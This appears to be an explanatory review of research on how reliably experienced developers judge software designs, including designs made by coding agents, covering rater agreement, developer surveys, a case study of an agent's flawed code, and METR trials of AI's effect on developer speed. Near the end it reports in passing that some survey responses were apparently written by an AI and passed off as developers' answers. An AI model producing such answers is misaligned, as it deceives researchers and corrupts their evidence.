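# How reliably experienced developers judge software designs produced by AI

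## What makes a judgement of software design reliable

Software design is the set of decisions about what parts a program has, what each part does and how the parts connect. It is separate from whether the program gives the right output. Programmers use the word for choices of very different size, from the interface of one component (the operations other code may call on it) to the architecture of a whole system. People used to make nearly all of these choices, but developers now hand many of them to coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write and change code over many steps with little human input. An experienced developer then reads the result and approves it or sends it back. How far that approval can be trusted depends partly on how well experienced developers judge designs in general, which researchers were measuring, on and off, long before AI produced any.

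### Two ways to divide an online shop

Two developers could design the same small online shop differently. The shop has product pages, a basket, a checkout and an emailed invoice. The first developer writes a separate part for each, and every part reads the price from the database and works out tax and discounts itself. The second adds a fifth part that only works out prices, and the other four call it. Customers see no difference, and an automated test that buys a kettle and checks the invoice total passes with both designs.

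A year later the owner wants to sell abroad, in a second currency and with different tax rates. In the shop with a pricing part, a developer changes that part, while in the four-part shop the developer has to find the price calculation in four places and make the same change in each. If the developer misses the calculation in the invoice, customers pay one amount and are invoiced for another.

In a well-known example, Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, divided a small program that produces an alphabetical index into modules (parts) in two ways. In the first version, each module handled one processing step. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the others, such as how the program stores lines of text. Both versions worked, but changing the storage format meant changing every module in the first version and only one in the second.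 Parnas also pointed out that the two versions could be identical in their runnable form, in which case no test of the running program could tell them apart.

So there is no quick way to check whether a design is good. A test can show in a second whether the shop charges the right total, but whether the pricing part was worth writing becomes clear only when somebody needs to change the prices, which may happen a year later or never. If the shop sells the same forty products in one currency until it closes, it never needed that part, yet every new developer had to read it. How much work a design causes depends on which changes are needed and who makes them. The German software firm itestra argues that maintainability, the ease of changing a program, depends not only on the program but also on the skills of the organisation that does the work and on how much flexibility that organisation wants,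 and where. In ordinary practice, nobody builds the rejected design, so even after a year there is no way to compare how much work each design would have caused.

### Agreement, accuracy and confidence

When there is no answer key, agreement among experts shows only that their judgements are reliable. Reliability is how far a judgement would come out the same from another expert, or from the same expert on another day. *An Assessment of the Consistency for Software Measurement Methods* borrows a similar definition from Carmines and Zeller, who call a procedure reliable to the extent that repeated tests give the same result. Validity is how far a judgement tracks its target, such as how hard the code will be to change. Low reliability limits validity, since experts who contradict one another cannot all be right, but experts can also agree and be wrong. Parnas thought that most programmers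 would propose something like the step-by-step division, so a panel of programmers in 1972 might well have agreed on the design that was harder to change.

One study comes close to checking experts' judgements of software design against a known result, because all the competing designs were built. Simula Research Laboratory in Norway hired four consultancies to build the same information system independently from one specification, at prices from about €18,000 to €61,000. Two software engineers, one with more than twenty years' experience and the other with ten, assessed how maintainable the four systems were. The laboratory later replaced its web platform, and the systems needed maintenance. Yamashita and Counsell (2012), in *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability*, recorded hours and defects while six professional developers carried out the same three tasks.

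Both experts had ranked System A first and System D second. They disagreed about which was worst, because one cared more about size and simplicity and the other about object-oriented principles, a common set of rules for structuring programs. System C, which one expert had ranked last, took the least effort, at 59 hours on average. It was followed by D at 63, A at 84 and B at 131, so the experts' shared first choice came third. The rank correlation between the two experts' rankings is 0.8, while the correlation with the measured order is 0.2 for one expert and −0.4 for the other.

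This evidence comes from only four systems and six observations. Each developer worked on two systems but went about twice as fast on the second, so Yamashita and Counsell kept only the first round. Even on the same system, times varied widely, and the two developers who worked on System A took 57 and 110 hours. The ranking also left out part of the experts' judgement. They had written that System C might be easy to change in small ways but that extending it significantly was unrealistic, and a single ranking could not show that distinction. The tasks turned out to be small to medium. Yamashita and Counsell call expert judgement the most accurate and flexible of the methods they compared, which is generous given that the experts' agreement with the measured outcome was 0.50, against 0.75 for a plain count of "code smells" (patterns in code that suggest a design flaw).

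A judge can be confident and still be wrong. *Introduction of Static Quality Analysis in Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises* (Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues, 2016) reports on work with five firms around Munich in 2010 and 2011. Representatives of three of the firms each rated the quality of a software system and stated how confident they were. The researchers compared these ratings with the output of Quamoco, an automated quality model that converts rule violations in code into German school grades, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). For maintainability, the model gave two of the systems a 6 and the third a 4.76. All three respondents gave better marks than the model did, with a confidence of 5 out of 7, although they already knew about the defects that the analysis tools had found.

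The respondents were confident in ratings that were more favourable than the model's, but the study had no independent assessment to settle the disagreement. Gleirscher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the people or the model came closer to the truth, so the study cannot show that owners overrate their own work. The model's grades are also questionable, since it gave the second-best overall grade to a system in which 79% of the code was duplicated. Pride is unlikely to fully explain the respondents' higher ratings, because one of the three rated an open-source medical records system that his firm had not built, and he too rated it more favourably than the model did.

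AI-made designs bring further complications, which a few terms help describe. A self-report is what developers say about their own work, speed or care, rather than what somebody else observes or measures. In a blind evaluation, the judge does not know whether a person or an AI made the work, so the label cannot influence the judgement, though a tidy appearance still can. Deference means accepting a generated design because of its source or appearance, without assessing it. It is hard to detect from outside because a reviewer who defers records the same approval as one who checks carefully and is satisfied. Automation bias is the broader tendency to accept an automated system's output and to look less hard for evidence against it.

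### One reviewer and the average of ten

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. When several developers score the same set of designs, the scores vary partly because the developers agree that some designs are better than others, and partly because they differ in taste, strictness and attention. The ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from the designs. It is 1 if the raters agree on the score for every design, and about 0 if knowing which design a score belongs to doesn't help predict the score, though estimates from small samples can fall slightly below 0. If all the designs are about equally good, the ICC will be low even when the raters' scores are seldom far apart.

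A study can report the ICC for one rater or for the average of all its raters, and the two can differ enormously. The Spearman-Brown formula connects them. With $r_1$ for the reliability of one rater and $r_k$ for that of the average of $k$ raters,

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

The reasoning behind it is short. If $r_1$ is 0.3, then 30% of the variation in one rater's scores comes from the designs and 70% from the rater. Averaging over $k$ raters leaves the 30 alone, because all of them are looking at the same designs, and divides the 70 by $k$, because their individual quirks partly cancel. For four raters that gives 30 parts out of 30 + 17.5, and for ten raters 30 out of 30 + 7. The formula gives the same results:

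- one rater: 0.30
- four raters: (4 × 0.3) / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 1.2 / 1.9 = 0.63
- ten raters: (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 3 / 3.7 = 0.81

If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers with a reliability of 0.30 who compare the same pair of designs will prefer the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two separate panels of ten, with a reliability of 0.81, would agree about 80% of the time.

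Published figures often describe the reliability of a panel, while everyday review is much closer to a single rater. A pull request (a proposed change to a code base, reviewed before it is accepted) may have only one or two reviewers. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate one rater's reliability from a panel's. In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) report 0.83 for the average of sixteen experts who rated programming interfaces, which implies about 0.23 for a single expert. Putting ten people on every review would solve the problem in theory, but *An Assessment of the Consistency for Software Measurement Methods* rejects even averaging several raters per project, on grounds of flexibility and cost.

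The formula also assumes that reviewers' quirks are independent and so cancel out, an assumption that is less safe for AI-made work. If all ten reviewers favour neat naming and thorough comments, the average keeps that shared preference in full, and the ICC counts it as agreement about the designs. If most reviewers are swayed by polish, the ICC could therefore be high even though their judgements have little validity.

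### How far developers agreed about ordinary code

*Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020) collected nearly 2,000 assessments of human-written Java classes from 70 professional developers, analysts and researchers. The classes (small units of a program, here one file each) came from nine open-source and commercial projects. Participants marked on a four-point scale how far they agreed with five statements about each class's readability, clarity of meaning, complexity, size and overall maintainability. At least three people rated each of the 519 classes in the final dataset.

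Of the 2,872 pairs of ratings for the same class, 73.4% differed on at least one statement. This is a strict measure, because a one-step difference on one of the five statements counts. The 17.2% of pairs that were more than one step apart on average across all five statements are better evidence of disagreement. A few raters contradicted each other almost completely. In one such case, the class had uninformative variable names but good documentation, and Schnappinger and colleagues thought one could argue for either verdict on every statement.

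*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024), a later analysis of the open-source part of this dataset, reports a more encouraging result, but one that overstates how much experts agree with each other. The average expert's ratings matched the experts' consensus with an F1 score of 0.88, on a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Each expert's own rating had gone into that consensus, often as one of only three, which raised the score. In addition, 78% of the classes in the full dataset were judged maintainable, so a rater who approved nearly everything would often match the consensus.

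Judges who share a workplace may disagree less. Within one company, Schnappinger and colleagues found the larger kind of disagreement in only 9.9% of pairs, but they could not say whether this was due to common habits or familiarity with the same business domain.

Two surveys by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, seem to give a much stronger answer. Both used Java snippets of at most 50 lines written by ChatGPT 3.5, so neither is evidence about human-written code. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) asked 390 programmers of mixed background in January 2024 whether such snippets were readable, with each person rating about seven of the 120. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.14 overall and 0.16 among the most advanced programmers. In July, *Assessing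 Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024) gave 30 of the snippets to ten JetBrains developers who had worked on a shared code base. The intraclass correlation (ICC), another agreement measure, was 0.78 for readability and 0.81 for whether the code separated its functions logically, the question nearest to design. Both count as good agreement by the usual convention, in which 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and most of the survey's other scales fell in those two bands.

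The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The July paper does not state whether its ICC describes one developer or the average of ten. If it is the average, one developer's reliability for readability is about 0.26, which is closer to the January figures (the two measures are related but not interchangeable). High agreement was also hard to reach in the January survey, because majorities called 93 snippets readable and only 16 unreadable, and measures that correct for chance tend to fall when almost everything belongs to one category. Sergeyuk and colleagues suspect that missing ratings in the earlier data contributed too, along with the mixed backgrounds. A common code base may well help, as it seemed to in the 2020 data, but these surveys do not show by how much.

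Inexperience does not explain all the disagreement, since Schnappinger's raters were professionals, some with up to 15 years' experience in quality assessment. For *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability*, Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023) asked 216 developers with one to four years' experience to rate twelve classes that the researchers had chosen for their known problems. These junior developers also disagreed about how complex the code was.

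All of these raters were looking at single classes or shorter pieces. Schnappinger and colleagues deliberately left out the connections between classes, which are most of what design means, because judging them would have taken the volunteers far too long. A 2005 experiment by Mäntylä, recounted by Yamashita and Counsell, came a little closer to judging design. It had people look for code smells and then decide whether to restructure the code. They agreed most about the simple smells, but their agreement on whether to restructure was low.

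## What experienced developers say about keeping control of design

Since 2025, several research groups have asked developers how much of the design they leave to coding agents and how they check the agents' work. Most developers said that they decide the design and the agent implements it. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, but one group also watched developers at work.

### Thirteen developers at work

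Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025 for their paper *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. All the developers had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what the software should do and trusts the AI's code without reviewing it carefully.

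Huang and colleagues found the 13 developers mostly through their own networks. Twelve were men, and their median experience was nine years. Each spent 45 minutes on a task they chose, thinking aloud over Zoom, and then answered questions for half an hour. The tasks ranged from debugging a production test suite to building a card game. For the survey, the researchers wrote to 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 249 responded. The 99 whose answers they kept had a median of ten years' experience, and 97 were men. The researchers sought out people who were positive about AI because they wanted respondents who knew the tools.

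Eleven of the 13 developers were building or changing something, while the other two were only debugging. All eleven kept control of the plan. Eight wrote it themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one had the agent polish a plan that a human had written. Two of the plans had 70 or more steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

The developers varied more in how they checked the agent's work. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change it made. Three watched what the agent was doing, rejected some of the software packages it tried to install, and checked the result mainly by trying out the program, without necessarily reading the code. The remaining developer wrote his own code and used the agent to explain the architecture.

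The nine who read everything were working in fields they knew, and the three who did not were working in unfamiliar ones. (The paper describes one of the nine as working inside his field in one passage and outside it in another, so the pattern may have an exception.) It is understandable that the three read less, since unfamiliar code is slow to read, but, as with Parnas's index program, trying out the result is a poor way to check its design.

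Huang and colleagues still count the three as being in control, because they set the requirements and supervised the agent. That definition seems broad enough to include almost any professional who works with an agent.

### Which design tasks they gave away

The survey did not ask about control of design, yet 50 of the 99 respondents mentioned that they drove the architecture or design themselves. An unprompted remark is better evidence than agreement with a leading question, although the silence of the other 49 could mean anything. Huang and colleagues also went through the free-text answers and counted how many described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of task. These are the counts that bear on design:

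| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Simple refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 14 | 0 |
| Brainstorming | 11 | 5 |
| Planning a single feature | 6 | 3 |
| High-level planning, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Complex refactoring or improving an architecture | 1 | 4 |
| Choosing technologies or libraries | 1 | 4 |
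| Business logic and tasks needing domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

Respondents were mostly happy to think about a design with an agent but unwilling to let it decide. One preferred to do high-level planning himself but went back and forth with agents a lot to find his blind spots. One of the developers the researchers observed told the agent to challenge his proposal. Still, the split of 13 against 23 shows disagreement rather than consensus. These counts record opinions about agents, and nobody counted how many architectures the agents got wrong.

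The developers under observation planned in the way that survey respondents described, but the observations give less support to the survey on checking. Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that experienced developers validate all of an agent's output, and one respondent reported reading every line before accepting it. Of the 13 developers observed, nine looked at every change and three did not necessarily read the code at all. They worked for a single 45-minute session while a researcher asked them questions. Those conditions strongly favour careful review, so nine out of 13 is more likely to overstate everyday reading than to understate it. An observer can also see only the reading part of a review, so the sessions do not show how many design flaws the nine caught.

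### An agent in a familiar code base

In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes adding a feature to CCMenu, a Mac application whose code he knows well. CCMenu sits in the menu bar and shows whether a project's automated builds have succeeded. It could already read build results from GitHub, and Doernenburg wanted it to work with GitLab, a similar service. He tried the task in the summer of 2025 with the coding tool Windsurf and the model Claude Sonnet 3.5, and again later with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5.

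He split the work into pieces. He first asked the agent for GitLab versions of three existing files, which build the requests to the service, fetch the build status and interpret the reply, and told it to leave the user interface alone. He accepted most of the result. Even the older model correctly matched GitHub's "repositories" to GitLab's "projects" and handled a difference in how the two services structure their replies. The code compiled and, on a quick scan, looked fine to him.

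It had a flaw, though. The agent's new functions always required a token, a string of characters that gives access to restricted information, but requests to either service for public information don't need one. CCMenu's existing code therefore marks the token as optional in most places, and Swift, the language it uses, then forces any code that receives the token to handle the case where it is missing. The flaw went unnoticed until the next step, when the new screens had no token to pass on and the compiler rejected the code. Doernenburg pasted the error message back into Windsurf (out of laziness, he admits) and got a working fix, which passed an empty string wherever the program had no token.

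He objects that this gives the empty string a new meaning. Other code now has to treat "empty" as "no token", a rule the compiler cannot enforce, and the workaround has to be repeated at every call to these functions. The proper fix was to add a question mark to the function's declaration, which makes the token optional again. Customers would see no difference until somebody had to change the code, as with the online shop that worked out its prices in four places.

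Doernenburg found other problems of the same kind:

- The agent proposed a cache (a store of earlier results, kept for speed) that the application did not need, and could give no reason for it.
- It wrote complicated logic for an overlap between user and organisation accounts that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. Pointing it to the right documentation was not enough to make it drop the idea.
- It wrote new code for building web addresses in several places, although CCMenu already had functions for that. The copies often left out features, such as a way to substitute another address during testing.
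- Both tools went badly wrong over the picture of the person who had started a build, which GitLab supplies only on a separate request. Claude Code kept answering that the picture's address was in the original reply, and in the end Doernenburg wrote that part himself.

Only some of this depended on knowing CCMenu. Any fluent Swift programmer might have objected to the empty string, and the account logic was a mistake about GitLab. But the duplicated address code looks complete by itself, and the changed lines don't show that better functions already exist in another file or that the copies lack a testing feature. To notice, a reviewer has to remember the rest of the program or look through it. The three developers whom Huang and colleagues watched working on unfamiliar tasks were badly placed to catch that sort of flaw, even if they had read every line.

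Familiarity alone was not enough either. Doernenburg missed the token mistake on his first look, and the compiler caught it. If the next step had involved only signed-in users, every request would have had a token and the compiler would not have caught the mistake.

Doernenburg calls his account an anecdote. He knew that an agent had written the code, he was looking for flaws, and no second developer reviewed his verdicts. The account is valuable because he gives reasons that others can check. A reader can compare one added question mark with a workaround at every call and decide whether he is right, which is impossible with a score on a four-point scale. He also did not simply dislike the tools, since he now uses the second one regularly. He felt he gained little from the first, but found that the second wrote better, though still not high-quality, code. Both models are well behind the current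 ones, so his list of mistakes may be out of date.

### What architects and other practitioners delegate

In July 2026, 22 people at a conference on software patterns in Germany spent 90 minutes discussing what AI should leave to humans. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports strong agreement that humans should keep architectural decisions, accountability, and the writing of rules that constrain AI agents. One participant's organisation has a document of such rules that only people may edit, because it has to be short and precise. Participants readily used AI for the work around a decision, especially for drafting architecture decision records, which are short documents that state a design problem, the decision and the reasons for it. Some used AI for more than this, and one described how Claude had agreed that a component should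 become a separate service and had then made the change itself.

The 18 people who filled in a questionnaire had a median of five years' experience in software architecture. Twelve were academics, and only five of the 18 rated themselves as proficient or expert.

The group judged how closely to check a proposal by its criticality, meaning how uncertain a decision is and how hard it would be to change. One participant was willing to accept things he did not fully understand if he could estimate how far the damage might spread. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but a developer who does not understand a decision is poorly placed to estimate how hard it would be to reverse. Doernenburg's empty string, for example, looked like a trivial repair. Another participant's answer was to keep each component well contained, so that its properties can be measured from outside and nobody needs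 to know its internals. Somebody still has to judge where the boundaries between components should go.

*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed a July 2025 survey of Microsoft developers, 223 of whom wrote substantive answers about design and planning. About 28% of these wanted an AI partner that would propose several quite different architectures and ask questions, and 21% wanted one that would look for gaps and risks in a design. Developers did not want AI to make the final decision in either role. Choudhuri and colleagues call this "bounded delegation". They argue that developers keep control of work tied to their accountability and professional identity, even when they think AI could plausibly handle it, so better models are unlikely to change what they delegate.

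Some of the quoted answers suggest otherwise. One developer expected AI to use the same familiar pattern for every problem, and another did not trust it to design anything because it hallucinates (makes things up). Both complaints are about AI's ability, so better models could resolve them.

A later survey suggests that both kinds of reason were at work. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) studied what four prominent early adopters had published about their methods in 2025. All four let agents draft and suggest but kept decisions about architecture, technology and boundaries for themselves. In August and September 2026, the researchers surveyed 242 people, including 171 regular users of coding agents. Developers now shared with agents two tasks that the early adopters had treated as human work, and the researchers attribute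 one of these shifts to agents' improved planning. Respondents almost unanimously kept accountability with people. This is roughly what one would expect if developers had held back planning because agents were bad at it, and accountability on principle. The comparison is loose because it sets four well-known programmers against a mostly Germany-based sample recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn.

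For *Using LLMs in Software Design*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 65 practitioners in June 2025 and examined 291 design conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared on GitHub. These were chats, not work by coding agents. Among the practitioners, 43 said they usually used LLMs to look up design knowledge, 31 to get a recommended solution, 27 to write code that fit a design, and 19 to check a design of their own. The benefits they named most often were that LLMs were better than a search engine (25) and caught design flaws early (22). The most common complaints were long-winded answers (32) and code that did not run (28).

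Not every programmer wants to keep control of design. One respondent reversed the usual division of labour and counted detailed architecture design among the tedious early jobs he was glad to hand over to AI so that he could concentrate on coding.

The shared conversations fit the claim that developers work through architecture with the AI instead of taking its first answer. The 52 architecture tasks took a median of 11 rounds of question and answer, and none ended after one. Tasks about standard design patterns took a median of two. In the survey, the most common answer, chosen by 40% of respondents, was that a design issue typically takes four to ten rounds, but only 23% of all tasks in the conversations fell in that range. The conversations and the survey answers came from different samples, so this does not prove that anyone misremembered, but most tasks can fall outside a range that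 developers call typical.

### What counts as careful review

Developers also differ widely in how much autonomy they give agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Respondents were least likely to give agents high autonomy in planning (34%) and most likely to in testing (53%). But the type of activity explained only about 2% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 28%. Developers therefore keep control of planning on average, but about a third of this sample gave agents high autonomy in it. The sample was less experienced than Huang's, and the largest group had programmed for three to five years.

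Just over half of respondents (54%) step in when an agent takes a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 57% pay extra attention to whether a pull request with a lot of AI-generated code is needlessly large or complex. It is less clear how thoroughly they review the code. While 105 respondents said they carefully review most or all generated code, 140 agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with it. Since the survey had 203 respondents, at least 42 must have said both. Their two answers can both be true only if their careful review usually means something other than reading each line.

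In addition, 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain, a trend that other researchers have measured directly. Careful review may not prevent this, developers may review less carefully than they say, or they may have been thinking of code that their colleagues approved.

No one yet has a good account of the standard professionals apply to AI-generated code, according to *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026). The paper is a registered report, which is a research plan published before the results are in. The researchers have collected 163 survey responses in Finland and plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals. Earlier research lists ways of checking code, such as reading it, running it or looking up documentation, but does not explain when reviewers decide they have checked enough, particularly when a deadline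 is close or they only partly understand the code. Some of the interviews will consist largely of repeated "why" questions. A developer who refuses to let AI review AI-written code might first say that he would otherwise lose track of the code, and then that this matters to him as a question of professional integrity.

Määttä and colleagues rightly argue that such questions cannot be answered without developers' own accounts. A quality metric can count duplicated lines, but it does not capture that an empty string changed what "optional" meant, or that an architect declined to delegate a task for fear of losing the skill. Developers' accounts also supply the criteria for measuring good design, such as fit with the existing code, how hard a decision is to reverse, and whether the design stays within the limits of the request.

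They are much weaker evidence of how well developers apply those criteria. The respondents chose to take part, and only about 6% of the people Huang's and Wang's groups invited did. Some answers may not have come from developers. Huang and colleagues discarded five responses that they suspected an AI had written, and Wu's group rejected one containing the words "A strong survey response would be:". Respondents also relied on memory and their own impressions, which can be quite wrong, as measurements of how fast developers work with AI have shown.

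Developers are also under pressure to appear careful, because admitting that they approve designs unread means admitting that they do their job badly. Ververs and colleagues expected this, so they asked about accountability only after respondents had divided up the tasks, to keep the subject from influencing those answers. The answers on accountability were nearly unanimous, which shows how strong the norm is but also means they can't be used to distinguish developers who follow it from those who don't. Wu and colleagues found that, of the 105 respondents who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% admitted to often approving at least one kind of agent action, such as running a risky command or opening a sensitive file, without looking closely.

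None of these researchers had anyone else assess the designs the developers approved. Huang and colleagues watched nine developers review every change, but had no second developer check the same changes for what the first had missed.

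## Developers' estimates of their own speed with AI

Researchers have directly checked one kind of self-report, developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them. Most of this work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. In 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, although they believed it had sped them up. The slowdown reflects tools from early 2025 and is now dated, but the programmers' mistake still bears on how far to trust what developers say about AI's designs.

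### A trial in the developers' own projects

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The developers worked on established open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and tried to break up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed. When it was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They logged the time they spent on each task, including any changes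 that a reviewer asked for.

At the end of the study, each developer estimated how much AI had changed the time the tasks took. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The last column of the table shows what each figure would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
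| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown has a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%, which roughly means that the data are compatible with anything from almost no slowdown to a severe one. The developers' mistake is more certain than the slowdown, because even if AI had increased their time by only 2%, their estimate would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

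The 19% is not a simple difference between averages. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly bigger: without AI, the developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average, against 106 for the others. To allow for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The term $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affected the time. Since $F$ accounts for the expected size of the task, $\beta$ captures the effect of allowing AI, and $e^{\beta} - 1$ converts it into a percentage. A $\beta$ of about 0.17 gives the 19% increase in time. The unadjusted average times with and without AI differed by 34%.

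These developers were also unusually hard for AI to help. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they knew well. One complained that the AI did not pick the right place to make a change. Another said it could not know why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. Doernenburg had similar trouble with duplicated code in CCMenu. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well save time in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

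### What the developers misjudged

The 16 developers were generally fairly good at judging time. The slowdown was measured from their own time logs, which agreed closely with screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, Becker and colleagues calculated a slowdown of 24% from the logs and 25% from the length of the recordings. The developers' forecasts also correlated with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They had some idea of where AI would help, too. The more time they expected it to save on a task, the less it slowed them down, and on tasks where they expected to save a third or more, it did not slow them down at all.

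The developers could record how long a task took, predict which tasks would be long and pick out the ones that suited AI. But they misjudged whether AI was saving them time overall, which they had no direct way to see because no developer did the same task both with and without AI. The exit survey asked for a single number covering the whole study, with 2 for twice as fast and 0.5 for half as fast. To work that out properly, a typical developer would have had to compare eight or nine tasks done with AI with seven different ones done without it, and allow for the size of each. Most people would probably answer from a general impression instead.

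The developers' expectations may have pushed that impression in AI's favour, since their estimate afterwards (20%) was close to their forecast beforehand (24%). Working with AI may also have felt easier. One developer said it took less effort and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

A third possibility is that developers noticed the time AI saved more easily than the time it added. When AI was allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to prompt the AI, wait for it and check its output. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes a similar shift in the industry, where code is now quicker to produce and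 human review is the next bottleneck.

The trial cannot separate these explanations. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the trial's two leaders, what caused the gap. Rush replied that the work did not fully answer that question.

### A second trial that many developers avoided

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when coding agents were spreading. Six months later, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that the trial's data were an unreliable guide to productivity and that they would have to measure it in other ways.

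METR (2026) published data on 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

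Developers' enthusiasm for AI made it hard to measure how much AI helped them. A growing share of the developers METR approached did not want to do half their work without it. Of those who joined the trial, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of it because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that stood to benefit most from AI, and METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates.

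Some other problems have less obvious effects:

- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off.
- Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.
- Some were less likely to finish tasks for which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them.
- Some said that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they had used AI.

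METR nevertheless believes, partly from talking to participants, that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a METR pilot study from November 2026, also suggests that results depend heavily on the model. All participants used AI to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes (further trains) a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study avoids the recruitment problem because nobody had to give up AI, but it compares two models and does not show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

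None of this shows whether developers still misjudge their speed. A mistaken belief can become accurate as the tools improve, even if developers get no better at judging. In early 2025, the developers wrongly thought AI was saving them 20% of their time. The central estimate for those who came back later that year was a saving of 18%, so the same belief would have been about right by then.

Some further evidence suggests that developers can tell where AI helps more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial's data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The missing tasks affect these figures too.

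### Large gains in surveys

In surveys, developers report much bigger gains than either trial measured. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers and most of the rest academics, researchers, founders and managers. The median respondent said that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

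Speed and value can differ because people take on different work when AI makes it cheap. METR gives the example of somebody who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long to build by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 90%, the overall speed-up is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

In a 40-hour week, this person has done work that would once have taken 156 hours, but 120 of those hours are for a website that nobody would have thought worth building before. Their answer of 3.9 would be honest and correctly calculated, but it would be a poor measure of how much more useful work they had done.

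METR doubts the accuracy of the survey answers, mainly because developers in the first trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively thinks this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but they may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps less. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public output for only two, and judged that both had exaggerated. The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

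The answers were fairly consistent with one another, and METR removed only 3% of responses for poor quality. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since somebody who overestimates AI's benefits can do so in answer to every question. Looking back at March 2025, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times. METR notes that this roughly matches what the developers in its first trial believed at the time, although the trial measured a slowdown. The two groups were different people and value is not the same as speed, so this is at most a hint that developers kept believing in a gain after the trial had found a loss.

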